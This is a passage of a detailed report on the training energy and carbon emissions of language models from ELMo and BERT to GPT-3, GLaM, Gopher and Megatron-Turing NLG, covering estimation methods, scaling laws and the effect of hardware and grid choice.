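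The amount of labelled data limits how long it is worth training a model, as it did for the Transformer on English–French translation. Unlabelled text is much easier to get. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) reports that the public web archive Common Crawl yields about 20 TB of text a month, most of it menus, error messages, duplicates and gibberish. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues filtered the April 2019 archive down to about 750 GB of clean English, and models trained on the unfiltered version scored worse on every task.

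Raffel and colleagues also tested what happens when text runs short. Each run processed 34 billion tokens, but some used a smaller corpus, so the model saw the same text repeatedly. On the question-answering benchmark SQuAD, the model answered 80.9% of questions exactly right with no repetition and 81.0% after 64 passes through a smaller corpus. The score fell to 79.8% at 256 passes and 70.9% at 4,096, probably because the model had begun to memorise the text. A model can therefore train on the same text dozens of times with little loss of accuracy, partly because the program hides different words each time. The model tested had only 220 million parameters, and the researchers expected larger ones to memorise sooner.

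The same model scored 50.3% on SQuAD without pre-training. Pre-training made almost no difference on English–French translation, where labelled data was plentiful (39.82 BLEU with it, 39.77 without).

### ELMo, BERT and GPT-2

ELMo came from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington. In *Deep contextualized word representations*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) trained recurrent networks to predict each word from the words before it or from the words after it. They made ten passes through a corpus of about 30 million sentences, or roughly a billion words. ELMo has 93.6 million parameters, according to *Analyzing the Generalizability of Deep Contextualized Language Representations For Text Classification* (2023). Adding ELMo's output to existing systems for six language tasks set a new record on each task.

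Training took two weeks on three GTX 1080 graphics cards. Strubell and colleagues estimated, by the same method as for the Transformer, that the run used 275 kWh of energy and produced 119 kg of emissions.

Google's BERT used a Transformer and could look at the words on both sides of a gap. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained the model to predict 15% of the tokens in each passage. They replaced most of these with a blank marker, swapped some for random words and left the rest unchanged. They also trained the model to judge whether one passage followed another in the original document. The corpus was 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. BERT-base had 110 million parameters and trained for four days on 16 TPU chips, while BERT-Large had 340 million and trained for four days on 64 chips. Training BERT-base for a million steps instead of 500,000 raised its accuracy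 by almost one percentage point on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

The usual emissions figure for BERT-base is 652 kg, from 1,507 kWh. Strubell and colleagues didn't have the power draw of Google's TPUs, so they used a report that Nvidia had trained "a BERT model" in 3.3 days on 64 V100 GPUs. That comes to about 5,070 GPU-hours, whereas Google used 1,536 chip-hours to train BERT-base and 6,144 to train the larger BERT. Patterson and colleagues later measured similar speeds for the V100 and the TPU v2 on large language tasks, so Nvidia had probably trained the larger model.

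The average power reading for the TPU v2, 221 W, allows a rough estimate of emissions from Google's own runs. At 372 g per kWh and excluding data-centre overhead, BERT-base would have used 340 kWh and emitted 126 kg, and BERT-Large would have used 1,360 kWh and emitted 505 kg. Stanford HAI's figure of 2.6 t for BERT-Large is about five times as high. None of these figures comes from a measurement of Google's training runs.

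OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) predicted the next word, like the forward half of ELMo, but used a Transformer with 1.5 billion parameters. Its corpus was 40 GB of text from eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. Strubell and colleagues reported that training took a week on 32 TPU v3 chips, based on a Reddit comment by its developers, but gave no figures for its energy use or emissions. If that time is right and each chip drew the 283 W that Patterson and colleagues later measured, the run would have used about 1.5 MWh and emitted roughly 0.6 t.

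### RoBERTa, or BERT trained for longer

In *RoBERTa* (2019), Liu, Ott and colleagues set out to replicate BERT and concluded that Google had stopped training it far too early. Their model is the closest thing to an experiment on the effect of more text and longer training. It kept BERT's architecture exactly, as *MosaicBERT* (2023) notes, though a larger vocabulary added some parameters.

RoBERTa changed BERT's training procedure in several ways. The hidden words were chosen afresh each time a passage came up, instead of being reused from a few fixed choices. The task of predicting whether two passages were consecutive was dropped because it turned out to be unnecessary. Training always used full-length passages of 512 tokens, where BERT had used 128 for 90% of its steps, and each batch held about 8,000 passages instead of 256. The training text was then increased from 16 GB to 160 GB by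 adding news articles, web pages and stories, and training ran for up to five times as many steps.

| Version | Text | Steps | Tokens processed | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | Energy (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 16 GB | 1,000,000 small | 0.04–0.13 trillion | 81.8 | 86.6 | 1.4 MWh |
| RoBERTa on BERT's text | 16 GB | 100,000 | 0.4 trillion | 87.3 | 89.0 | 8 MWh |
| With ten times the text | 160 GB | 100,000 | 0.4 trillion | 87.7 | 89.3 | 8 MWh |
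| Trained three times as long | 160 GB | 300,000 | 1.3 trillion | 88.7 | 90.0 | 24 MWh |
| Trained five times as long | 160 GB | 500,000 | 2.1 trillion | 89.4 | 90.2 | 40 MWh |

BERT's token count is a range because it depends on whether the batches were larger when the passages were shorter. The RoBERTa energy figures assume that 1,024 V100s each drew 325 W for one day per 100,000 steps. Liu and colleagues give that hardware and duration for the 100,000-step run, and the figures for the longer runs are scaled from it.

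Training RoBERTa on ten times as much text for the same number of steps added 0.4 points on SQuAD 2.0 and 0.3 on MNLI, and used no more energy. Training for five times as many steps added another 1.7 and 0.9 points and used about 32 MWh more. The largest gain came from the first change, from BERT to RoBERTa on the same text, but that change combined a better training procedure with at least three times as many tokens processed. Liu and colleagues also point out that their larger dataset was more varied, so the experiment can't separate the effects of size and variety.

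Longer training probably needed the extra text, but Liu and colleagues' main comparison doesn't test this because it has no 500,000-step run on the small corpus. A run of that length would have gone through BERT's 3.3 billion words roughly 500 times, well into the range where repetition worsened the performance of Raffel and colleagues' smaller model. With 160 GB of text, it made about 50 passes. Even the longest run showed no sign of overfitting, and Liu and colleagues thought the model would benefit from more training.

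The version of RoBERTa that set the records was trained for 500,000 steps. At 372 g per kWh, it would have emitted about 15 t, compared with 5.5 t in Stanford HAI's series. The 5.5 t figure matches either a one-day run on a coal-heavy grid or a five-day run on an unusually clean one, so it may be for the shortest run. If the 15 t estimate is used, emissions rise about 40-fold from RoBERTa to GPT-3, instead of 107-fold.

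### T5 and Meena

Raffel and colleagues built Google's T5 (2019) based on their experiments. It treats every task, including translation and answering questions about a passage, as turning one text into another. In pre-training, it learned to fill in short stretches of text removed from each passage.

One T5 experiment compared ways of using four times as much computing. On SuperGLUE, a set of hard language-understanding tasks, the standard model scored 71.4. Training it for four times as many steps raised the score to 74.7, making the model four times as large raised it to 78.0, and doubling both steps and size raised it to 77.2. Developers could therefore improve results by using more computing for longer training or larger models. The largest T5 had 11 billion parameters, 50 times as many as the standard model.

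Google trained T5 for 20 days on 512 TPU v3 chips in Taiwan. Patterson and colleagues measured 310 W per chip and calculated that the run used 85.7 MWh of electricity and emitted 46.7 t of CO2 equivalent. Taiwan's grid emitted 545 g per kWh. In Georgia, where Google trained Meena three months later, generating the same electricity would have emitted about 36 t.

Meena was a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 40 billion words of public social-media conversations. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) had people judge whether its replies made sense and were specific to the conversation. Across versions of the model, lower perplexity correlated strongly with better ratings (R² = 0.93), which gave the team a reason to keep lowering it. They trained the best version for 30 days on 1,024 TPU v3 chips, which used 232 MWh and emitted 96.4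 t.

Meena used 2.7 times as much energy as T5, though it had less than a quarter of the parameters. Patterson and colleagues explain that Google trained T5 only until its accuracy was good enough. Meena, by contrast, went through its corpus of 61 billion tokens 164 times, processing about 10 trillion tokens, by Adiwardana and colleagues' count. The true number of passes may be lower, since they also mention 738,000 training steps, which at their batch size would be about 50. The model started to overfit even with this much data, so the team randomly switched off parts of the network during training to prevent it.

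Meena used the Evolved Transformer, which Adiwardana and colleagues compared with an ordinary Transformer at close to Meena's size. After the same number of training steps, the Evolved Transformer had a perplexity of 10.2 and the ordinary one 10.7. The lower perplexity shows better quality, but the comparison doesn't measure the energy saved.

| Model | Text | Parameters | Hardware and time | Published energy | Published emissions | Basis |
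|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 1 billion words | 94 million | 3 GTX 1080, 14 days | 0.275 MWh | 0.119 t | Estimated |
| BERT-base | 3.3 billion words | 110 million | 16 TPU v2, 4 days | 1.5 MWh | 0.652 t | Estimated from Nvidia's run |
| BERT-Large | 3.3 billion words | 340 million | 64 TPU v2, 4 days | – | 2.6 t | Estimated |
| GPT-2 | 40 GB | 1.5 billion | 32 TPU v3, 7 days | – | – | – |
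| RoBERTa | 160 GB | 355 million | 1,024 V100, about 1 day per 100,000 steps | – | 5.5 t | Estimated |
| T5 | 750 GB | 11 billion | 512 TPU v3, 20 days | 85.7 MWh | 46.7 t | Measured |
| Meena | 40 billion words (341 GB) | 2.6 billion | 1,024 TPU v3, 30 days | 232 MWh | 96.4 t | Measured |

"Measured" means that Google recorded the chips' power and running time and the data centre's energy overhead. The emissions figures still depend on an average carbon intensity for the grid.

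Up to 2021, Stanford HAI's series omits T5 and Meena and goes straight from RoBERTa to GPT-3. Including them makes the growth look much smoother. T5 emitted 47 t in September 2019 and Meena emitted 96 t in December, each the largest known run at the time. GPT-3 then emitted about six times as much as Meena.

### One run, many uses

A 2017 translation model did one job, so its training emissions belonged to that job. A pre-trained model serves as the starting point for many, and each team that uses it only has to adapt it. This second, shorter stage is called fine-tuning. It continues training on a small labelled dataset for the task, and usually adjusts all the parameters. A fair figure for one use would be:

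Emissions per use = pre-training emissions ÷ number of uses + emissions from adapting the model

T5's pre-training emissions come to 4.7 t per team if 10 teams adapt the model, and 47 kg per team if 1,000 do. Emissions per model can therefore rise steeply without emissions per use rising, but only if the number of uses grows at least as fast. Training T5 took about 310 times as much energy as training ELMo, so T5 would need about 310 times as many uses to match ELMo's training energy per use. Developers can't know how often a model will be used when they publish it, and people who download it don't have to report what they do with it. The argument fits Meena less well, since Google trained it only for conversation.

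Pre-training also complicates the survey of 95 models, which relied on the training times that researchers reported. Someone who had adapted BERT to answer questions could reasonably have reported only the hour of fine-tuning, or included the four days of pre-training as well. For BERT-Large, including pre-training increases the chip-hours by a factor of more than a thousand.

### What adaptation costs

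Devlin and colleagues reported that anyone could reproduce their results from the pre-trained model in at most an hour on one Cloud TPU, which has four chips. A full hour on those chips uses about 0.9 kWh. Pre-training BERT-Large took 1,536 times as many chip-hours.

However, most teams run more than one job. Devlin and colleagues recommended trying every combination of two batch sizes, three learning rates (how far each step moves the parameters) and three training lengths. Those 18 jobs take up to 72 chip-hours and 16 kWh. At that rate, 85 teams each adapting BERT-Large to one task would use as much energy as its pre-training. Strubell and colleagues' grammar model did not start from a pre-trained language model of this kind. Tuning it for a new dataset took an estimated 2,880 GPU-hours, 40 times as many accelerator-hours as the 18 BERT jobs. The tasks and chips were different, so the ratio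 is only a rough guide to how much computing a team saves by starting from a pre-trained model.

Fine-tuning doesn't always take so little computation. In their standard experiments, Raffel and colleagues pre-trained for 524,288 steps, then fine-tuned for 262,144 steps on each of seven benchmarks, using the same batch size throughout. Fine-tuning on all seven took about 3.5 times as many steps as pre-training. Their pre-training was short for the time, and they gave every task the same number of steps, including small ones that needed fewer. Still, fine-tuning can use most of the energy when researchers test one modest model on many tasks.

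Some teams also repeat the energy-intensive pre-training stage. Google trained a BERT model on biomedical text for a search tool that helped scientists find research on COVID-19. According to Patterson and colleagues, training took six days on 64 TPU v3 chips and used about 2.8 MWh, roughly twice the energy estimated for the original BERT-Large. Net emissions were only 0.13 t, because the chips ran in Oklahoma, where Google had bought a lot of wind power.

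## GPT-3 in 2020

In 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. The training run used about 1,287 MWh of electricity, 5.5 times as much as Meena's, which had been the largest known run for only a few months. The usual estimate of GPT-3's training emissions is 552 t of CO2e. OpenAI's own readings support the energy figure, but the emissions figure also depends on an assumption about the grid's carbon intensity that could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

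### Rebuilding the 552 t estimate

Patterson and colleagues made the estimate in 2021. They started from the run's total compute and divided it by the speed at which Nvidia's V100 chips had worked:

3.14 × 10²³ FLOP ÷ 24.6 × 10¹² FLOP per second = 1.28 × 10¹⁰ GPU-seconds, or 3.55 million GPU-hours

3.55 million GPU-hours × 330 W = 1,170 MWh

1,170 MWh × 1.10 (PUE) = 1,287 MWh

1,287 MWh × 0.429 kg per kWh = 552 t CO2e

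People often describe the run as 10,000 GPUs working for 14.8 days, which comes to the same number of GPU-hours. Neither figure came from OpenAI, and neither affects the result, since 1,000 GPUs working for 148 days would have used the same energy.

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP | OpenAI |
| Speed per V100 | 24.6 trillion FLOP per second | OpenAI |
| Power per V100, with its share of the server | 330 W | OpenAI |
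| PUE | 1.10 | OpenAI |
| Number of GPUs | 10,000 | An Nvidia press release |
| Training time | 14.8 days | Calculated from the rows above |
| Carbon intensity | 0.429 kg per kWh | Assumed, using the US average |

The measured processor speed affects the emissions estimate most. A V100 can in theory do 125 trillion operations a second, five times what OpenAI measured. Using the theoretical speed would have given an estimate of about 109 t.

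The assumption about the grid was later stated as fact. In 2021 Patterson and colleagues wrote that they had used the US average for the Microsoft data centre where OpenAI trained the model. In their 2022 paper, they wrote that the data centre's energy mix "matched" that average, and cited the earlier paper as the source. The 552 t figure still appears in tables by Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, and by Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi (2026), in *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI*, where it is labelled an estimate.

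### If the grid was cleaner or dirtier

Keeping the electricity at 1,287 MWh and changing only the grid gives these totals:

| Grid | Carbon intensity (kg per kWh) | GPT-3's emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Oklahoma data centre, where it trained the later model GLaM | 0.088 | 113 t |
| US average in 2020 | 0.429 | 552 t |
| Taiwan, where Google trained T5 | 0.545 | 701 t |

The highest total is six times the lowest. The Oklahoma figure is in effect a net one. The local grids of the Google data centres that Patterson and colleagues examined in 2021 give a fairer range for an American site, from 0.201 kg per kWh in North Carolina to 0.478 in Iowa. On those grids, GPT-3 would have emitted between 259 t and 615 t.

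Stanford HAI's figure of 588 t is about 7% higher than Patterson and colleagues'. Reaching 588 t with the V100's rated 300 W and no data-centre overhead would require a grid that emits 0.55 kg per kWh. The gap between the two figures is small compared with the uncertainty about the grid, and their closeness doesn't reduce that uncertainty, because both are estimates.

The 552 t is about what a passenger jet emits in three round trips between San Francisco and New York, and the 1,287 MWh was 0.012% of the electricity Microsoft used in 2020. Stanford HAI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model, emitted 72,816 t, more than 120 times its own estimate for GPT-3.

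### Why OpenAI wanted so large a model

In 2019, language models usually had to be fine-tuned on thousands of labelled examples to do a new task. To avoid this, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, put an instruction and typically 10 to 100 worked examples into the model's input and had it continue the pattern, without changing its parameters. GPT-2 had been poor at this kind of task, answering only 4% of the questions in one benchmark correctly.

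But transformer language models had kept improving as they grew from 100 million parameters in 2018 to 17 billion in early 2020. Brown and colleagues hypothesized that the ability to learn from examples in the input would also grow with size. They tested this with GPT-3, which was ten times larger than any earlier model that used all its parameters on every input. After seeing a few examples, GPT-3 correctly answered 71.2% of the questions in TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark. No fine-tuned system that also had to answer from memory had done better.

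The guess had some mathematics behind it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had measured how a model's error falls as it grows. All ten of them also worked on GPT-3. They trained Transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens, and found that the loss (the average error in predicting the next token) followed simple power laws:

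L = (N₀ ÷ N)^0.076 for a model with N parameters and plenty of text

L = (D₀ ÷ D)^0.095 for a large model with only D tokens of text

L = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.050 for a training compute of C, divided in the best way between size and text

N₀, D₀ and C₀ are constants that depend on how the text is split into tokens. Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, since 2^−0.076 is about 0.95. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. These gains are small but predictable, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the loss departing from the trend at the largest sizes they trained.

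### Size or text?

The compute of a run depends on both the size of the model and the amount of text:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. The model uses about one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction, and about four more operations to compute the corrections. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, this comes to 3.15 × 10²³ operations, almost exactly the total that OpenAI published. On a given chip and grid, emissions therefore grow with the product of parameters and tokens, and a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text.

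Kaplan and colleagues treated the loss as the sum of two parts, where S is the number of training steps and S₀ is another constant:

L = (N₀ ÷ N)^0.076 + (S₀ ÷ S)^0.76

Doubling the number of training steps cuts the second part of the error by about 41%, so that part soon becomes too small to matter. Doubling the model's size cuts the first part by only 5%, so it remains the main source of error for much longer. Most extra compute should therefore go into size. In the best fit, model size N grew as C^0.73 and the amount of training text D grew as C^0.27, where C is compute, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times as large on about 1.9 times as much text.

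*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that this seems to contradict the exponents, since the loss falls faster with more text (0.095) than with more parameters (0.076). But the 0.095 applies to a large model that has no new text left to train on, whereas Kaplan and colleagues assumed unlimited text.

GPT-3 followed the advice to favour size, with 300 billion training tokens, or 1.7 per parameter. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens to isolate the effect of size. The 552 t figure excludes these versions, which had 25 billion parameters in total. By the formula above, they would have added about 14% to the main run's compute and nearly 80 t to its emissions, at the same speed and on the same grid.

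### Chinchilla and the emissions OpenAI could have avoided

Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper, found that Kaplan and colleagues had the balance between model size and training tokens wrong. It used over 400 trained models to estimate the best balance in three ways. One method fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each, with as many tokens as the budget allowed. For each budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models lacked capacity and larger ones saw too little text. Across budgets, the best size grew as C^0.49 and the number of tokens as C^0.51, where C is training compute. The other two methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.50, and 0.46 and 0.54, so a developer who doubles model size should also roughly double the number of tokens.

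Hoffmann and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues partly to the learning rate, which developers lower gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same long schedule. When they measured a model's loss partway through, its learning rate was still too high, so the loss looked worse than that of a model that had finished a shorter schedule. Many of their models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, questions the confidence intervals that Hoffmann and colleagues reported, but that dispute is about precision, and GPT-3 is far from the recommended balance.

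DeepMind compared Chinchilla with its earlier language model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%.

By this standard, GPT-3 was trained on far too little text. For a model of 175 billion parameters, Hoffmann and colleagues give 3.7 trillion tokens in their table and 4.2 trillion in their text, so GPT-3 was trained on 7% to 8% of the recommended amount. Their table also implies that GPT-3's compute would have suited a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens.

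That model would have been better than GPT-3 but emitted the same 552 t. To cut emissions, OpenAI would have had to train a smaller, better-proportioned model that only matched GPT-3's quality. Nobody in the study did this, so the saving can only be estimated roughly. On one set of Wikipedia articles, Chinchilla had a perplexity of 7.16 and Gopher 7.75, which makes Chinchilla's loss 3.9% lower. Under Kaplan and colleagues' compute law, a model with the old proportions would need about 2.2 times the compute to lower its loss by that much. If GPT-3 had the same room for improvement, OpenAI could have matched it with a little under half the compute and avoided about 300 t.

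This estimate is uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that Chinchilla's larger training set may have included some test text, and they had also switched to a better optimiser. GPT-3 had slightly more training text for its size than Gopher, so its saving may have been smaller. The saving was also apparent only in hindsight, because the experiments that revealed it came after GPT-3's training run.

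The same result could also justify far larger runs. Training a 175-billion-parameter model on the recommended amount of text would take 12 to 14 times GPT-3's compute. With the same chips and grid, that run would emit 6,800 to 7,800 t. Bahi and colleagues note that several later models, including LLaMA, trained on even more text than the Chinchilla balance suggests, which raises training energy. One reason to train a smaller model on more text is that it takes less energy each time someone uses it.

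### The same size of model on the French grid

BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, almost the same as GPT-3. Its published footprint is a small fraction of GPT-3's, and Luccioni and colleagues compared the two, along with OPT, a model of 175 billion parameters from Meta. The table below uses their figures for electricity and PUE, then moves each run to the other grids:

| Model | Electricity, with overhead (MWh) | Grid where it trained (kg per kWh) | Emissions there | On the US average (0.429) | On the French grid (0.057) |
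|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1,287 | 0.429 (assumed) | 552 t | 552 t | 73 t |
| OPT | 353 | 0.231 | 82 t | 152 t | 20 t |
| BLOOM | 520 | 0.057 | 30 t | 223 t | 30 t |

Training GPT-3 emitted about 19 times as much carbon as training BLOOM, because its grid emitted 7.5 times as much per kilowatt-hour and it used 2.5 times as much electricity. Newer chips probably explain much of the difference in electricity. BLOOM trained on Nvidia A100s, one generation newer than GPT-3's V100s, and needed 1.08 million GPU-hours to GPT-3's 3.55 million. Luccioni and colleagues caution that the models also differ in architecture and in the amount of text they were trained on, which makes an exact comparison difficult.

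Differences between electricity grids can hide differences in training efficiency. OPT's training emitted nearly three times as much carbon as BLOOM's, but on the same grid BLOOM's would have emitted about 50% more than OPT's. On American electricity, BLOOM would have emitted 223 t, close to the mistaken 220 t in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*.

Comparisons of GPT-3 and BLOOM often use totals that cover different things. Bahi and colleagues' table lists 552 t for GPT-3 and 24.7 t for BLOOM, a 22-fold gap, but the GPT-3 figure includes the data centre's overhead while the BLOOM figure covers only the GPUs. Luccioni and colleagues' table has a similar inconsistency, since the 1,287 MWh it lists for GPT-3 includes overhead and the 433 MWh for BLOOM does not.

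### What idle power and manufacturing add

Idle power and manufacturing accounted for about half of BLOOM's 50.5 tonnes of carbon emissions. Most of the idle power went to servers that were switched on but not in use.

Adding idle power to GPT-3's estimate in the same proportion as BLOOM's would be a mistake. OpenAI's 330 W reading already covers the server's whole draw, including idle power, and the PUE covers cooling and power conversion. Luccioni and colleagues started their BLOOM estimate from the GPUs' rated power alone, so they had more to add.

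Neither of GPT-3's published figures includes manufacturing emissions. BLOOM's were 11.2 t, or about 10 g per GPU-hour, counting the GPU and its share of the server. At that rate, GPT-3's 3.55 million GPU-hours would add about 37 t, or 7% of its operational emissions. This is only a rough estimate because OpenAI used older servers. Manufacturing made up 22% of BLOOM's total. The share is smaller for GPT-3 because the American electricity used to train it emitted much more carbon per unit than the electricity used for BLOOM. With manufacturing included for both, GPT-3 emitted about 12 times as much as BLOOM.

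Development work before the final run would add far more emissions than hardware manufacturing. Meta's researchers estimated that the whole OPT project emitted roughly twice as much as its final run, and the BLOOM project used 2.7 times as much electricity as its final run. If the same ratios held for GPT-3, the whole project emitted between 1,100 t and 1,500 t.

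## Sparse and dense language models of 2020 and 2021

While OpenAI was training GPT-3, Google was building sparse models, which have more parameters than GPT-3 but use only a small part of them on each token. Published emissions for three of these runs are between 5 t and 72 t. Other developers kept enlarging dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Stanford HAI estimates that the largest dense model of 2021, Megatron-Turing NLG, emitted 1,432 t. In 2022, Patterson and colleagues drew on one of the sparse models when they forecast that the field's total training emissions would level off within the decade and then fall.

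### How a mixture of experts works

In an ordinary Transformer layer, every token passes through the same small network after the attention step. A mixture of experts replaces that network with many, called experts, and adds a gating network that chooses which of them process each token. Du, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *GLaM*, describe a Google language model with 64 experts in every other layer. A token passes through one of these layers in four steps:

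1. The gating network takes the token's numbers and gives each of the 64 experts a score, which softmax converts into a probability.
2. The layer sends the token to the two experts with the highest probabilities.
3. Each of the two processes the token separately.
4. The layer averages their outputs, weighted by the gating network's probabilities, and passes the result on.

The other 62 experts do no computation for that token. The next token may go to a different pair, out of 2,016 possible pairs. The gating network is trained along with the rest of the model. Du and colleagues added a penalty for spreading tokens unevenly, because the network might otherwise send tokens to only a few experts and leave the others idle.

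A sparse layer that has 64 experts of a billion parameters each, and sends each token to two of them, stores 64 billion parameters but uses only two billion per token. Doubling the number of experts would double the stored parameters but barely change the computation per token, so parameters can grow much faster than compute. GLaM has 1.2 trillion parameters, of which 96.6 billion (8%) are active on each token. The rule that training takes about six operations per parameter per token still gives a rough total for such a model if only the active parameters are counted.

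The chips still have to hold all of a sparse model's parameters, so it needs more chips than a dense model that does the same arithmetic. Du and colleagues note that this raises the cost of running a sparse model, especially when few people use it.

### GShard and Switch Transformer

GShard is Google software for splitting a model across many chips. In April 2020 Google used it to train a model that translates between many languages. The model had 619 billion parameters, of which about 1.5 billion (0.25%) were active on each token. Patterson and colleagues measured the run for their 2021 study. It took 3.1 days on 1,024 TPU v3 chips in North Carolina, used 24.1 MWh and emitted 4.8 t gross, or 4.3 t net.

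Training GPT-3 emitted 552 t, about 115 times as much as training GShard. GPT-3's run did 24 times as much arithmetic, GShard's TPUs did 2.2 times as much arithmetic per watt as GPT-3's V100s, and the average American grid assumed for GPT-3 emitted 2.1 times as much per kilowatt-hour as North Carolina's, where GShard was trained. GShard's sparse design explains only part of the difference in arithmetic. GShard's model only translated, while GPT-3 was a general-purpose model, so the comparison doesn't show what a sparse GPT-3 would have emitted.

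Switch Transformer followed in October 2020, with 1.5 trillion parameters, of which only 0.1%, again about 1.5 billion, were active. Fedus and Zoph (*Switch Transformers*, 2021) simplified the routing by sending each token to a single expert. With the same computing resources, they pre-trained models based on the smaller versions of T5 up to seven times as fast, and got a fourfold speed-up over the largest T5.

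The Switch Transformer run that Patterson and colleagues examined took 27 days on 1,024 TPU v3 chips in Georgia. It used 179 MWh and emitted 72.2 t gross, or 59.1 t net. The run used twice as much energy as T5, which Google had trained a year earlier, because Google used the faster design to train for longer and so did twice as much arithmetic.

The total number of parameters is a poor guide to what a sparse model can do. After fine-tuning, Switch Transformer answered 47.5% of the questions in the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. GLaM has slightly fewer total parameters but about 64 times as many active ones, and it answered 75.8% after seeing a single example. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to GLaM's much larger experts.

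### What made GLaM cheaper than GPT-3

Google trained GLaM in August and September 2021 on 1,024 TPU v4 chips in Oklahoma. The run processed 600 billion tokens, used 456 MWh and emitted 40.2 t. Across 29 language tasks with a few worked examples, GLaM averaged 68.1 and GPT-3 averaged 65.2. Patterson and colleagues summarised the comparison in 2022 as a 14-fold cut in carbon, which splits into energy and location:

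Energy: 1,287 MWh ÷ 456 MWh = 2.8

Location: 0.429 kg per kWh ÷ 0.088 kg per kWh = 4.9

Together: 2.8 × 4.9 ≈ 14

Location is the larger factor, and its effect depends on Google's clean-energy purchases in Oklahoma, which the figure of 0.088 kg per kilowatt-hour already reflects. On the average American grid, GLaM's electricity would have emitted 196 t, so the reduction would have been 2.8-fold.

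The 2.8 itself owes less to the sparse design than one might expect. GLaM has about half as many active parameters as GPT-3 but processed twice as much text, so the two runs did nearly the same arithmetic:

GLaM: 6 × 96.6 billion × 600 billion = 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP

GPT-3: 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP

Nearly all of the energy saving in the full run must therefore have come from the chips and the software that kept them busy. Based on these totals, each TPU v4 performed about 77 trillion operations a second while drawing 326 W, compared with 24.6 trillion at 330 W for each of GPT-3's V100s.

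GLaM's design let it match or beat GPT-3 on most of Du and colleagues' average scores after only 280 billion tokens of training. By then it had used 213 MWh, a sixth of GPT-3's energy, and emitted 18.7 t. It had done about half as much arithmetic as GPT-3, so the sixfold energy saving came from roughly a twofold gain in the model and its training text and a threefold gain in hardware and software.

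Better text alone can't explain the factor of two. Du and colleagues did filter their web pages for quality, and a smaller model did better when trained on the filtered pages than on the unfiltered ones. But they also trained a dense model with 137 billion parameters on the same dataset as GLaM. Given a few examples, it averaged 57.1 on tasks that involve writing an answer and 66.8 on tasks that involve choosing one, compared with 58.8 and 68.4 for GPT-3 and 61.6 and 71.4 for GLaM. The dense model did worse than both, even though it used 40% more parameters per token than GLaM.

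The advantage of sparsity nearly disappeared in smaller models. Of two models with about nine billion active parameters, the sparse one scored 53.0 on the writing tasks and the dense one 52.4. On the other tasks, they scored 63.6 and 63.7 respectively. Developers of the largest models had the most to gain from sparsity, as they did from using Transformers instead of recurrent networks.

### Gopher

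Training DeepMind's Gopher, a dense model with 280 billion parameters, used 1,066 MWh and emitted 352 t, according to estimates in *BLOOM* based on data in DeepMind's paper. That is 0.33 kg per kWh, the same as Patterson and colleagues' net figure for Google's Georgia data centre in October 2020.

The 1,066 MWh probably excludes the data centre's overhead, as that table's figures for OPT and BLOOM do. Adding Georgia's 10% overhead gives 1,173 MWh and 387 t, close to DeepMind's own estimate of 380 t. Using the Georgia grid's gross carbon intensity of 0.403 kg per kWh instead would raise the total to 473 t.

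Gopher took about 1.6 times as much computation as GPT-3 but used slightly less electricity because it ran on TPU v3 chips. Its larger size improved performance on many tasks. On 79 of the 152 tasks DeepMind tested, Gopher beat the best of its smaller versions, which had up to 7.1 billion parameters, by more than 25%. The gains were much smaller in mathematics, logic and common-sense reasoning.

### Megatron-Turing NLG and its 1,432 tons

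*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary et al., 2022) describes the largest dense language model of the period, which had 530 billion parameters and set records on several language benchmarks.

The 1,432 t in Stanford HAI's series is probably an estimate from Lacoste and colleagues' calculator, but the inputs are unclear.

The model's size allows a rough estimate of its energy use and emissions. If Microsoft and Nvidia trained it on 300 billion tokens, as OpenAI and DeepMind did with GPT-3 and Gopher, the run would have needed three times GPT-3's arithmetic. On the average American grid, it would have used about 3,900 MWh and emitted 1,670 t with hardware as efficient as GPT-3's, or about 1,250 MWh and 540 t with hardware as efficient as GLaM's.

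The published figure of 1,432 t is near the top of this range. It would be right if the model was trained on hardware of GPT-3's generation, but Nvidia released the more efficient A100 in 2020, so the figure may well be too high. If the true figure was nearer 540 t, GPT-3 would have the highest emissions in Stanford HAI's series up to 2021, and the rise since AlexNet would be about 59,000-fold instead of 143,000-fold.

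| Model | Parameters | Active on each token | Energy (MWh) | Published emissions (t) | Carbon intensity (kg per kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
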